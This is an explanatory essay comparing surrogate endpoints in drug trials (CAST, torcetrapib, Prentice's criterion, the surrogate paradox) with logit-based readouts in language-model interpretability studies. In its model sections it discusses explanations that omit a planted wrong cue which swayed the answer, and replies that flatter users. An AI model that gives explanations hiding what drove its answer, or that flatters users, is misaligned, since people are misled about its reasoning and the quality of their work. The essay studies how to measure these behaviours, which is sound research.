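δ = 1 − P(p*) / Σ P(p)

where the sum runs over the candidate pronouns and each probability depends only on the text before the gap.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60% to "he", 25% to "she", 10% to "they" and 5% to "xe". If p* is "he", the two methods differ 40% of the time. This is the lowest rate possible with these probabilities, and it arises only because sampling doesn't always choose the most likely pronoun. If the rest of the sentence fits "they" so well that p* becomes "they", the methods differ 90% of the time. The second cause of disagreement is the part of the template after the gap, which the model may never have written itself, and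 this cause would remain under greedy decoding.

With two options and no text after them, a sampled answer differs from the top-scoring option with probability at least 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the logit difference. This minimum is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3. Counts of top-scoring options and counts of sampled answers therefore diverge most on near-ties, where a small intervention is also most likely to flip the top option.

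Across the six models and three datasets, the two methods' verdicts on whether the model had misgendered someone conflicted in 20.2% of cases. On a dataset of sentences researchers had written by hand, the correlation between the verdicts ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun. On another dataset, where Subramonian and colleagues built the templates from the models' own continuations, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. This difference would be expected from the second cause, although some of the agreement on the second dataset is built in because both methods use the same text. The low correlations may also arise because verdicts vary little when most of them are "correct".

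All of these comparisons use unmodified models. A score that is wrong by the same amount on every prompt could still track the effect of an intervention. Researchers can only test this by intervening and measuring both the score and the written text.

### A planted cue and two endpoints

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did this for a claim about self-explanation. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may make up a plausible story from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a certain option, which was always wrong. In three models (Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), this cue raised the share of answers naming the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations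 mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases, but a model could use the cue without mentioning it, so the text alone couldn't show which of the two the models were doing.

In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the residual stream that encodes which option the expert had named. Such a direction was easy to find, and it reconstructed differences between activations under different cues with an R² of 0.94 or more on new questions, where 1 is perfect. The intervention, at the last token of the original question, either erased the activation's component along this direction or replaced it with the value from a run in which the expert named another wrong option. The model then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because", with the answer X held fixed.

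The study has two outcome measures. The "mechanistic endpoint" is a readout, taken from the next-token distribution just before the first word of the explanation. Let p be this distribution with the original cue, p′ the distribution when the expert names the other option, and p* the distribution after the intervention. Then

effect = Σ (p* − p) · u / Σ (p′ − p) · u, with u = log p′ − log p

and both sums running over the vocabulary. A value of 1 means that the intervention moved the distribution as far as really changing the cue would. The "observable endpoint" is the explanation itself, 48 tokens of greedy text. Eftekharizadeh scored each text by how much more probable it was under the other cue than under the original one, and compared the scores with and without the intervention. If the intervention doesn't change the text, the effect is exactly zero.

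Eftekharizadeh had specified the observable endpoint as primary in the protocol, and it was almost always zero. In the first of three runs with different random seeds, it was zero in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements on the smaller Qwen model, 2,975 of 2,988 on the larger one and 1,987 of 2,010 on Llama. Eftekharizadeh still reported it as the primary endpoint instead of making the readout primary after seeing the results. Nor did Eftekharizadeh treat the zeros as evidence that the interventions had no effect, since greedy decoding produces different text only when a shift in scores changes which token scores highest. A deliberately large edit at the same place did change the text, so the method worked. But Eftekharizadeh did not strengthen the real interventions, because increasing their strength until the text changed would have been a search for a result.

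The readout could register far smaller effects. The largest was on Llama 3.2 3B, where erasing the direction moved the distribution by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The confidence interval excluded zero. The effect also exceeded that of a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations, in all three runs. Many studies would stop there. Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control, a direction fitted by the same procedure to the same activations after randomly reassigning the option labels on each training question. This direction carries no information about which option the expert named, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits it made were of about the same size. Most of the apparent effect therefore doesn't depend on the cue's identity. (The match is imperfect, since scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit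 compares.)

A similar problem arose in an earlier experiment, which patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run. The readout moved by 0.194 when the patch came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 when it came from a run with a different cue. Misaligned token positions had caused the movement, and after a correction the difference between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero. In a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the component did pass the scrambled-label test, with an effect of 0.0005, but the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones, and that difference in size could explain the result.

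It is hard to draw a conclusion about explanations from either endpoint. The readout covers one position, and even its largest effect is so small that a reader would be very unlikely to see any difference. The zeros are also compatible with the cue slightly influencing every explanation. Sampling many explanations instead of decoding one greedily would give a graded measure, but detecting a shift this small would take a very large number of samples, as it does for very rare behaviors.

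### What a single sample can hide

Text can also fail to show a large effect. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2024) mainly argues for testing steering on open-ended text, but it gives an example of this problem. The example uses a vector meant to make Llama 2 7B myopic, meaning that it prefers immediate rewards. The researchers told the model that it was farsighted, asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended the prompt with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait, so the vector seemed to have failed.

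The next-token distribution looks very different. Without steering, the top tokens were "option" at 39%, "latter" at 31% and "wait" at 14%, and none of the top ten was myopic. With steering, "latter" and "immediate" were tied at 39%, followed by "shorter" at 10% and "short" at 6%. Steering had moved more than half of the probability to myopic words, and the text that Pres and colleagues saw came from one random draw.

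The readout was informative here because the prompt stopped just before the word that nearly decided the answer. In free conversation, researchers usually don't know in advance where that word will come, but they can draw more samples instead. With the nucleus setting of 0.9 used here, "latter" would come up in about 41% of draws, and the chance of getting it five times in a row is about 1%.

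## Treatments that improved a marker and harmed patients

A readout can fail to show an effect on the text, or show one too small to matter. The mismatch was worse in two large drug trials, where the drugs changed a marker as their developers had hoped, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who didn't.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Heart attack survivors who develop ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats might prevent some of these deaths. Beta blockers, a type of heart drug, reduced deaths, but according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing the extra beats or in some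 other way.

A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats effectively and safely. The main study, CAST, started enrolling patients in 1987 to test encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients needed to have at least six extra beats an hour and at most mild symptoms from them. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to find out whether the drugs worked. Patients continued only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and runs of several in a row fell by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had responded well enough to continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

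This selection made the trial a favorable test of the idea. Every patient who took a drug had already shown the desired change in the marker, so failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

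Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5. Fainting, nonfatal heart attacks and bypass operations were about equally common in both groups. These events matter more to patients than a count of extra beats, but a trial that recorded only these events would also have missed the harm. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

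The trial continued with moricizine alone, under the name CAST-II, but also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that it was stopped because too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely.

The observation behind CAST, that extra heartbeats predict sudden death, was correct. But it came from patients whose extra beats varied naturally, so it did not show what would happen if a drug suppressed those beats.

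### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more cholesterol in the low-density particles in their blood (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in the high-density particles (HDL) have fewer. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and related particles. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed et al., 2021) describes how researchers in Japan found families with mutations in the CETP gene who had very high HDL cholesterol and low LDL cholesterol. This suggested that a drug that blocked CETP could have the same effect. In rabbits, blocking CETP also slowed the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries.

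Torcetrapib was the first drug of this type to reach a large trial, called ILLUMINATE. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes how 15,067 patients took either atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen 72.1% from its starting level and LDL had fallen 24.9%. Torcetrapib looked like a success on both markers. Patient Care Online reported that in the week the trial ended, an executive at Pfizer, the drug's maker, told investors the company was preparing to apply for approval.

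Pfizer stopped the trial on December 2, 2006, after its safety board counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. In the final analysis, patients on torcetrapib had a 58% higher rate of death than the others (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%) and a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. Nurmohamed and colleagues list 49 deaths from cardiovascular causes with torcetrapib and 35 without. They list 40 deaths from other causes with torcetrapib and 20 without, including deaths from cancer (24 and 14) and infections (9 and 0).

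Researchers suspected off-target effects, which a drug has by acting on something other than its intended target. In the torcetrapib group, systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, blood potassium fell, and sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. Aldosterone is a hormone that makes the body retain salt, so its rise is consistent with the other changes. Torcetrapib also made adrenal cells in culture release more aldosterone, and it raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP for it to block. These findings are good evidence that the drug had an off-target effect, but weaker evidence that this effect caused the deaths.

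Comparisons within the torcetrapib group don't establish how the drug caused harm. Patients whose potassium fell or bicarbonate rose by more than the median had a higher risk of death. Yet according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients with a larger rise in blood pressure had a lower death rate than those with a smaller one. These differences weren't randomized, so patients who reacted strongly to the drug may have differed in other ways. Barter and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that blocking CETP might itself have done harm.

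Later drugs that block CETP help distinguish between the possibilities. In *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* (2021), Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues pooled 15 trials of four such drugs. The table gives their estimates for cholesterol, which differ from ILLUMINATE's because they combine several trials and compare each drug with a placebo. The ratios in the last column come from the largest trial of each drug, as reported by Nurmohamed and colleagues. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with the drug, though the trials did not all count the same events.

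| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Ratio of major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +52% | −20% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | +29% | −1% | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | +130% | −38% | 0.91 |

All four drugs raised HDL cholesterol, but only anacetrapib clearly reduced events and only torcetrapib clearly increased them. Evacetrapib raised HDL more than twice as much as torcetrapib but did not change the number of events. None of the three later drugs increased deaths or had torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. Something specific to torcetrapib therefore probably caused the harm, as Schmidt and colleagues also conclude.

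*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of the HDL hypothesis, objects that torcetrapib's off-target effects would have had to do an implausible amount of damage, both causing the extra deaths and cancelling the benefit expected from higher HDL and lower LDL. But most of that expected benefit comes from HDL, so the objection is much weaker if raising HDL prevents few deaths or none. Evidence from dalcetrapib, which the review also cites, suggests that this is the case. The drug raised HDL with almost no change in LDL, blood pressure or aldosterone, and patients did not benefit. HDL was therefore a poor guide to patient outcomes even for a drug with no obvious side effects, and torcetrapib probably also caused harm of its own.

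### LDL cholesterol, a surrogate that has held up

LDL cholesterol has a much better record as a surrogate for heart attacks and related events. Part of the evidence comes from randomized trials of drugs that lower it in different ways. Statins block an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks cholesterol uptake in the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors help cells clear LDL from the blood. Drugs with these separate mechanisms all reduce heart attacks, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit of statins to some property other than lowering LDL.

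Larger reductions in LDL also bring larger benefits. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that cardiovascular risk falls by about 22% for each mmol/L (38.67 mg/dL) reduction in LDL, with more benefit from longer treatment. A researcher can therefore use LDL to predict roughly how much a new drug will help.

Genetic studies add a third kind of evidence. Some people inherit gene variants that keep their LDL slightly low for life. Mendelian randomization compares people with and without such a variant. Because inheritance is close to random, the comparison resembles a very long trial. One analysis of 102,837 people looked at variants in the genes for CETP and for the targets of the three kinds of drug. The variants all lowered the risk by about the same amount for the same difference in LDL and in the protein that LDL particles carry.

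Evacetrapib looks like an exception, since it lowered LDL by more than a third without reducing cardiovascular events. Nurmohamed and colleagues, some of whom work for a company developing another CETP blocker, argue that the trial was too short, at 26 months, and that the standard test exaggerated the fall in LDL. They have an interest in this explanation, but the anacetrapib trial gives it some support. The benefit in that trial took about three years to become visible. The standard test put LDL 41% lower with the drug than without it, but a more accurate method, used on 2,000 of the patients, put it only 17% lower, so even a well-supported surrogate can mislead when researchers measure it badly.

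Torcetrapib is a more serious exception. In ILLUMINATE it lowered LDL from 80 to 58 mg/dL, or by 0.57 mmol/L. At a 22% reduction in risk per mmol/L, that predicts about 13% fewer cardiovascular events, perhaps a smaller reduction in so short a trial, but patients who took the drug had 25% more. The statin trials had shown that lowering LDL helps, but they could not show that a new drug would have no other effects. Moderate doses of statins also raise the risk of diabetes by about 11%, which LDL does not reflect. Doctors accept this risk because trials that counted heart attacks showed that the benefit is larger.

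### Causal patterns of failure

A decade before ILLUMINATE, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified surrogate failures into four patterns by cause in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Each pattern could also arise when researchers intervene on a language model.

A marker can vary with a disease without causing it, either because both have a common cause or because the disease produces the marker. A drug that changes only such a marker doesn't help the patient. HDL cholesterol may be one of these markers. Gene variants that change HDL alone show no association with heart disease, according to Nurmohamed and colleagues. But Schmidt and colleagues found in their genetic analysis that HDL, not LDL, seemed to account for the lower risk in people with little CETP. Similarly, a steering vector meant to increase a language model's honesty could make the model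 label more false statements as false when asked, without changing whatever leads it to make false statements itself.

The marker may also be on a causal path while the disease has other paths that the treatment doesn't affect. Improving the marker then helps patients, but less than the improvement suggests. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that several factors often contribute to the outcomes patients care about, which dilutes the effect of a treatment that acts on only one of them. A drug that lowers LDL by 1 mmol/L still leaves more than three quarters of the cardiovascular risk. Similarly, ablating the components that make a model repeat a user's opinions might leave it just as likely to praise the user's mediocre poems.

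A treatment can also help patients in a way that the marker doesn't reflect, so a trial that relies on the marker may lead researchers to abandon a good drug. Before CAST, this was one possibility for beta blockers, which might have prevented deaths by some means other than suppressing extra beats. The corresponding intervention in a model would change the later sentences of a reply without changing the scores at its first token.

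Finally, a treatment can have effects unrelated to the disease process. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure is one example, and the effects of CAST's drugs may be another. Similarly, a vector strong enough to lower a sycophancy score could make a model's replies less accurate or coherent, and a score computed from two answer letters would not detect the damage.

A drug can fit more than one pattern. If HDL is off the causal path, torcetrapib fits both that pattern and the one in which a drug has effects of its own. Telling the patterns apart helps in deciding what to check next. A marker off the causal path, or a disease with several paths, can make a useless or weak drug look good, but neither explains why a drug would kill people. For a drug to do that, it must cause harm by a route the marker does not reflect, or researchers must have been wrong about which direction of change in the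 marker is better.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better values of the surrogate go with better values of the target outcome, yet the treatment worsens the target outcome. Chen and colleagues' own version is stricter, because it requires that improving the surrogate would itself improve the target outcome. They show that the paradox can occur even then, and even when the surrogate meets one of several formal definitions, such as the one based on Prentice's criterion (once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the target outcome).

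If the effects are linear and the same in every patient, a short formula describes them:

total effect = a · b + d

Here a is the change that the treatment causes in the surrogate, b is the change in the target outcome that each unit of the surrogate causes, and d is the treatment's effect on that outcome by all other routes. Improvements count as positive. A researcher who sees that a is positive and believes that b is too will expect the treatment to help. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that this inference can be wrong for three reasons.

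The direct effect d may be negative and larger in magnitude than a · b. This probably happened with torcetrapib, where some other effect outweighed the benefit of lower LDL. Similarly, an intervention on a model could reduce flattery through the mechanism behind the score but increase it more through another.

Confounding can also give researchers the wrong sign for b. They usually estimate b from people whose surrogate levels differ naturally, and those people differ in other ways too. Suppose a substance in the blood is slightly harmful, but exercise raises it. People who exercise live longer, so high levels are correlated with longer lives, even though a drug that raises the level shortens lives. With a language model, differences between prompts could be the confounder. If users who sound upset get both higher agreement scores and more flattering replies, the score and the flattery will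 be correlated across prompts, whether or not lowering the score with a vector reduces the flattery. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter definition, confounding alone cannot produce the paradox, because the true value of b must be positive.

The third reason is that a and b can differ from patient to patient. A treatment may improve the surrogate in patients for whom the surrogate doesn't matter and worsen it in those for whom it does. Suppose 100 patients take a drug meant to raise a protective marker. In 80 of them, the drug raises the marker by 10 points, but the marker has no effect on survival. In the other 20, the drug lowers the marker by 10 points. For these patients, each 10-point rise in the marker lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, and each 10-point fall raises it by the same amount. The drug has no other effects.

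| Patients | Change in marker with the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths if the marker rose 10 points in everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for whom the marker doesn't matter | +10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 for whom it does | −10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| All 100 | +6 on average | 14 | 18 | 10 |

The drug raises the marker by 6 points on average. Raising the marker in everyone would save lives, 4 of them for a rise of 10 points. Multiplying the two averages therefore predicts 2.4 fewer deaths with the drug, but 4 more patients die. The error arises because the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

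average(a · b) = average(a) · average(b) + covariance(a, b)

The covariance is negative here because the drug raises the marker only where b is zero. The drug has no direct effect, and confounding did not bias the estimate of b. A larger trial that measured only the marker would estimate the 6 points more precisely but lead to the same wrong conclusion. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can check against observed data.

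The same numbers could arise with 100 prompts. A vector might lower an agreement score on 80 factual questions, where the model never flatters anyone, and raise it on 20 requests for feedback, where a higher score goes with more flattering replies. The average score would improve while the replies became more flattering.

When the score and the behavior come from different prompts, b in the formula is zero and d is the whole effect, because an A/B score does not mediate the vector's effect on a separate conversation. In Fleming and DeMets's terms, such a score is always off the causal path, and it is useful only if the vector tends to change the score and the behavior together. If the score is taken at the first token of the reply itself, b can be nonzero.

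Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the vector, record the change in the score and the change in the reply, and check whether the score and the behavior improve on the same prompts. Doctors can't make this comparison in a trial, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody can tell from the results which patients are the 20.

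## Whether the surrogate carries the whole effect

A doctor who can't identify those 20 patients can still compare patients who end up with the same marker value. If the treated patients do better or worse than the untreated ones, the drug may be acting in a way the marker doesn't reflect. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice turned this comparison into the first practical criterion for a surrogate.

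### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a measure as a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not how large it is.

To make the definition checkable, Prentice stated a condition on the rate at which patients fall ill or die during a trial. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, rewrote it for outcomes that either happen or don't. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the target outcome. The criterion is

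P(Y = 1 | S, T) = P(Y = 1 | S)

The criterion requires that patients with the same value of the surrogate have the same risk, whichever treatment they received. Suppose that 5% of patients with a normal marker die, compared with 20% of those with a raised one, whether or not they take a drug. The drug increases the share of patients with a normal marker from 50% to 80%, so deaths fall from 12.5% to 8%, and the criterion holds. Now suppose that the drug also has a side effect that adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death at either marker value. The criterion fails, because the marker improves as before but 13% of treated patients die.

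The reason the criterion works is that the overall risk under a treatment is an average over the values of the surrogate:

P(Y = 1 | T) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, T) · P(S = s | T), with the sum running over all values s

Under the criterion, the first factor doesn't depend on T. The treatment can therefore affect the outcome only if it changes the second factor, the surrogate's distribution.

Prentice needs two more conditions to reason in the other direction, from a changed surrogate to a changed outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, so P(Y = 1 | S) must differ from P(Y = 1). The changes in the surrogate must also not cancel out, as they would if a drug moved some patients from medium to low risk and raised the risk of others by the same total amount.

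A measure can meet the criterion for some treatments and not for others. Prentice expects that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a score that works for comparing steering vectors may not work for comparing ablations.

Prentice's main example shows how demanding the criterion is. To evaluate breast cancer screening sooner, researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis had the same risk. A definition that meets one requirement may well fail the other.

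Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that meet the criterion. In one large prevention trial, the treated and untreated groups differed in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but their death rates from coronary heart disease did not differ as expected. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full benefit and may never make up for the earlier exposure. If so, two people with the same blood pressure today could have different risks.

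### The proportion explained

The criterion is all or nothing, so Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how close a surrogate comes to meeting it. They estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, without and then with an adjustment for the surrogate:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If no effect remains after the adjustment, the proportion is 1. If the adjustment changes nothing, it is 0.

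They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. The drug reduced the log-odds of a heart attack or coronary death by 0.261. After they adjusted for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial, the reduction was 0.131. Cholesterol therefore explained 50% of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

The upper limit looks absurd, but the proportion explained isn't really a proportion. In the linear formula from the previous section, the total effect is a · b + d, where a · b is the part that passes through the surrogate and d is the rest. Without confounding, the adjustment leaves d, so

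proportion explained = a · b / (a · b + d)

The proportion of the effect carried by the surrogate lies between 0 and 1 only if the effects through the surrogate and through other routes don't have opposite signs. If the surrogate's route brings a benefit of 3 and other routes a harm of 1, the total effect is 2 and the proportion is 3/2, or 150%. If the harm is 4, the proportion is 3/(−1), or −300%. For torcetrapib, the fall in LDL predicted about 13% fewer cardiovascular events, but patients had 25% more, so LDL's proportion is roughly −50%. When benefit and harm nearly cancel, the total effect approaches zero and the proportion can take almost any value.

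The estimate also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log-odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds.

Even a true proportion of 1 is hard to demonstrate. In the cholestyramine trial, the effect that remained after the adjustment was not statistically significant, so the data were consistent both with Prentice's criterion and with a surrogate that missed half the effect or more. Yet a common version of the test, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, treats a statistically insignificant remaining effect as absent. A trial barely large enough to detect the drug's effect will pass this part of the test most easily, because it is unlikely to detect any effect that remains. Guidelines for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate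 endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describe the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Freedman and colleagues calculated how strong the evidence must be to show that a surrogate explains much of a treatment's effect. Suppose the surrogate explains the whole effect. If the effect is twice its standard error, as in the cholestyramine trial, researchers have a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. If the effect is four times its standard error, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is only 25%. Drug trials rarely find effects much larger than four standard errors, but researchers who study language models can often do so by running more prompts. An effect of two standard errors on 100 prompts becomes about eight on 1,600.

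Measurement error also makes the criterion harder to test in medicine. Cholesterol varies from day to day, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of the drug's effect through cholesterol, and some effect remains even if the criterion is true. A logit computed on a fixed prompt has almost no such error.

### Comparing unlike patients

Even in a randomized trial, patients in the two groups who have the same marker value may differ in other ways. This problem comes from comparing patients by marker value, so more data can't solve it.

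Suppose half of all patients are robust and have a normal marker with or without the drug. The other half are frail and have a raised marker. The drug brings their marker back to normal, which halves their risk of death.

| Patients | Marker without the drug | Marker with the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | Normal | Normal | 4% | 4% |
| Frail half | Raised | Normal | 32% | 16% |
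| All | Half normal | All normal | 18% | 10% |

The drug works only through the marker and prevents almost half of the deaths. But among patients with a normal marker, 4% of the untreated and 10% of the treated die. Prentice's criterion fails because the untreated patients with a normal marker are all robust, while half of the treated ones are frail.

Frailty is a confounder here, since it affects both the marker and the risk of death. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that the criterion holds if the treatment has no effect except through the surrogate and no unmeasured confounder affects the treatment and the outcome, or the surrogate and the outcome. Randomizing the treatment removes confounding between treatment and outcome but, as Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized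 experiments*, not between surrogate and outcome. Recent work therefore often uses a weaker form of the criterion. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026), for example, requires treatment and outcome to be independent only among patients with the same surrogate value and baseline characteristics. That would solve the problem in the table only if doctors had measured frailty.

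In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different solution, principal surrogacy. They group patients by the pair of values the surrogate would take, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and call each group a principal stratum. The treatment can't change which stratum a patient belongs to, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is fair. Their main requirement, causal necessity, is that the treatment has no effect on the outcome in strata where S(0) = S(1). The marker in the table meets this requirement. It stays the same in robust patients, whose risk also stays the same, and it changes in frail patients, whose risk falls.

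With a good surrogate, the treatment should also change the outcome in strata where it changes the surrogate. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, generalize this with a surface that gives the treatment's effect on the outcome for each pair of surrogate values.

Nobody observes both S(0) and S(1) for one patient. A treated patient with a normal marker could be robust or frail, so researchers need further assumptions to estimate the effect in each stratum. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave two counterexamples to principal surrogacy, a measure that predicts the treatment's effect well but fails the criterion and another that meets the criterion but is useless for prediction. Meeting the criterion also does not rule out the surrogate paradox.

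### What the criterion requires of a language model

For language models, one surrogate meets Prentice's criterion by construction. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) · …

How likely a model is to give each reply depends only on the decoding settings and the probabilities of all possible next tokens after each text it could have written so far. If two interventions produce the same probabilities after every such text, they produce the same distribution of replies under the same settings, so knowing which intervention a researcher used doesn't help predict the reply. The same is true of any behavior that a judge assesses from the text alone.

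Nobody can use this surrogate, because the table is too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 200 tokens, the table has about 10⁹⁹⁵ rows for a single prompt. A logit difference at the first position of the reply compares two of the 100,000 entries in one row.

If the target outcome is the first token and only "Yes" and "No" are possible, the logit difference determines the probability of each, and the criterion holds exactly. If other tokens are possible, researchers need the whole row of logits. Even the whole row may not be enough if the target outcome is a behavior in a long reply. Suppose one intervention changes only the logits for the first token, while another also changes those for every later token. Both could lower the same logit difference by 2, yet have very different effects on how much the model flatters its user.

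Researchers can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, so they observe both S(0) and S(1), as well as both replies. If the model samples its replies, they can draw many in each condition to estimate how often the behavior occurs. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many clinical trials would not show how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome vary together from patient to patient. With a language model, researchers can calculate how the two effects vary together across a list of prompts.

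Researchers can also test causal necessity directly by sorting prompts into principal strata, according to whether the intervention changes the score. If the intervention makes replies more flattering on prompts where the score doesn't change, the score misses part of the effect. If the score changes but the replies don't, as in almost all of Eftekharizadeh's measurements with the planted cue, a change in the score is poor evidence of a change in the text.

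Researchers can also change the surrogate by itself, which doctors can't do with a patient's cholesterol because any treatment that changes it may have other effects. For example, researchers can add 2 to the logit of "Yes" at the first position, without editing any activations, and let the model continue. This shows how much of the reply depends on that logit. If a steering vector that moves the logit by the same amount has a different effect on the replies, the vector also acts through something else.

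### Three patches with almost the same readout

An experiment in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) provides a test of the criterion. The model, Qwen3.6 27B, read a short passage and a table that matched four languages with letters, such as Japanese with K and Swedish with V. It then had to give the letter for the passage's language without being told the language.

Mazaheri patched in activations from a run on a passage in another language. If the patch transferred the language, a model reading a Japanese passage with activations from a Swedish one should answer V. The donor prompt had its own table, so the model couldn't get V by copying the donor's answer.

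The readout came from a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the model's final token scores. Mazaheri recorded how high the name of the donor's language ranked among all tokens, on a scale where one unit is about a tenfold improvement in rank. He measured behavior by which of the four letters the model chose, and by a margin that compares the score of the letter for the donor's language with the scores of the other wrong letters.

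All three patches were at layer 39. One replaced the whole residual stream, one the output of the attention block, and one the output of a single attention head. They raised the readout by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 respectively, which are within 12% of one another. They raised the margin by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, so the largest effect on the margin was 7.4 times the smallest. The residual stream patch switched the model to the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs of prompts, the attention block patch in 1, and the single-head patch in none.

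The criterion requires the surrogate to have the same relationship to the outcome under every intervention. Here, a researcher who knew only that the readout had risen by about 1.7 could not tell whether the answer was likely to change, but could if they also knew which activation Mazaheri had patched. The readout differed slightly between patches, but even if each unit of readout corresponded to as much margin as in the residual stream patch, the gap of 0.20 between the highest and lowest readouts would account for only about 13% of the gap in margin.

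The readout was also a weak predictor of which prompts each patch affected most. Across the 80 pairs, its correlations with the margin were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08 for the three patches, and two of these were distinguishable from zero.

Mazaheri concludes that the readout is uncalibrated but informative. The size of a shift doesn't show how much an activation influences the answer, but the readout picks up something the model uses. When Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the donor's language from the residual stream, the model chose the predicted letter 11 to 19 percentage points less often. Removing a random direction of the same size made almost no difference.

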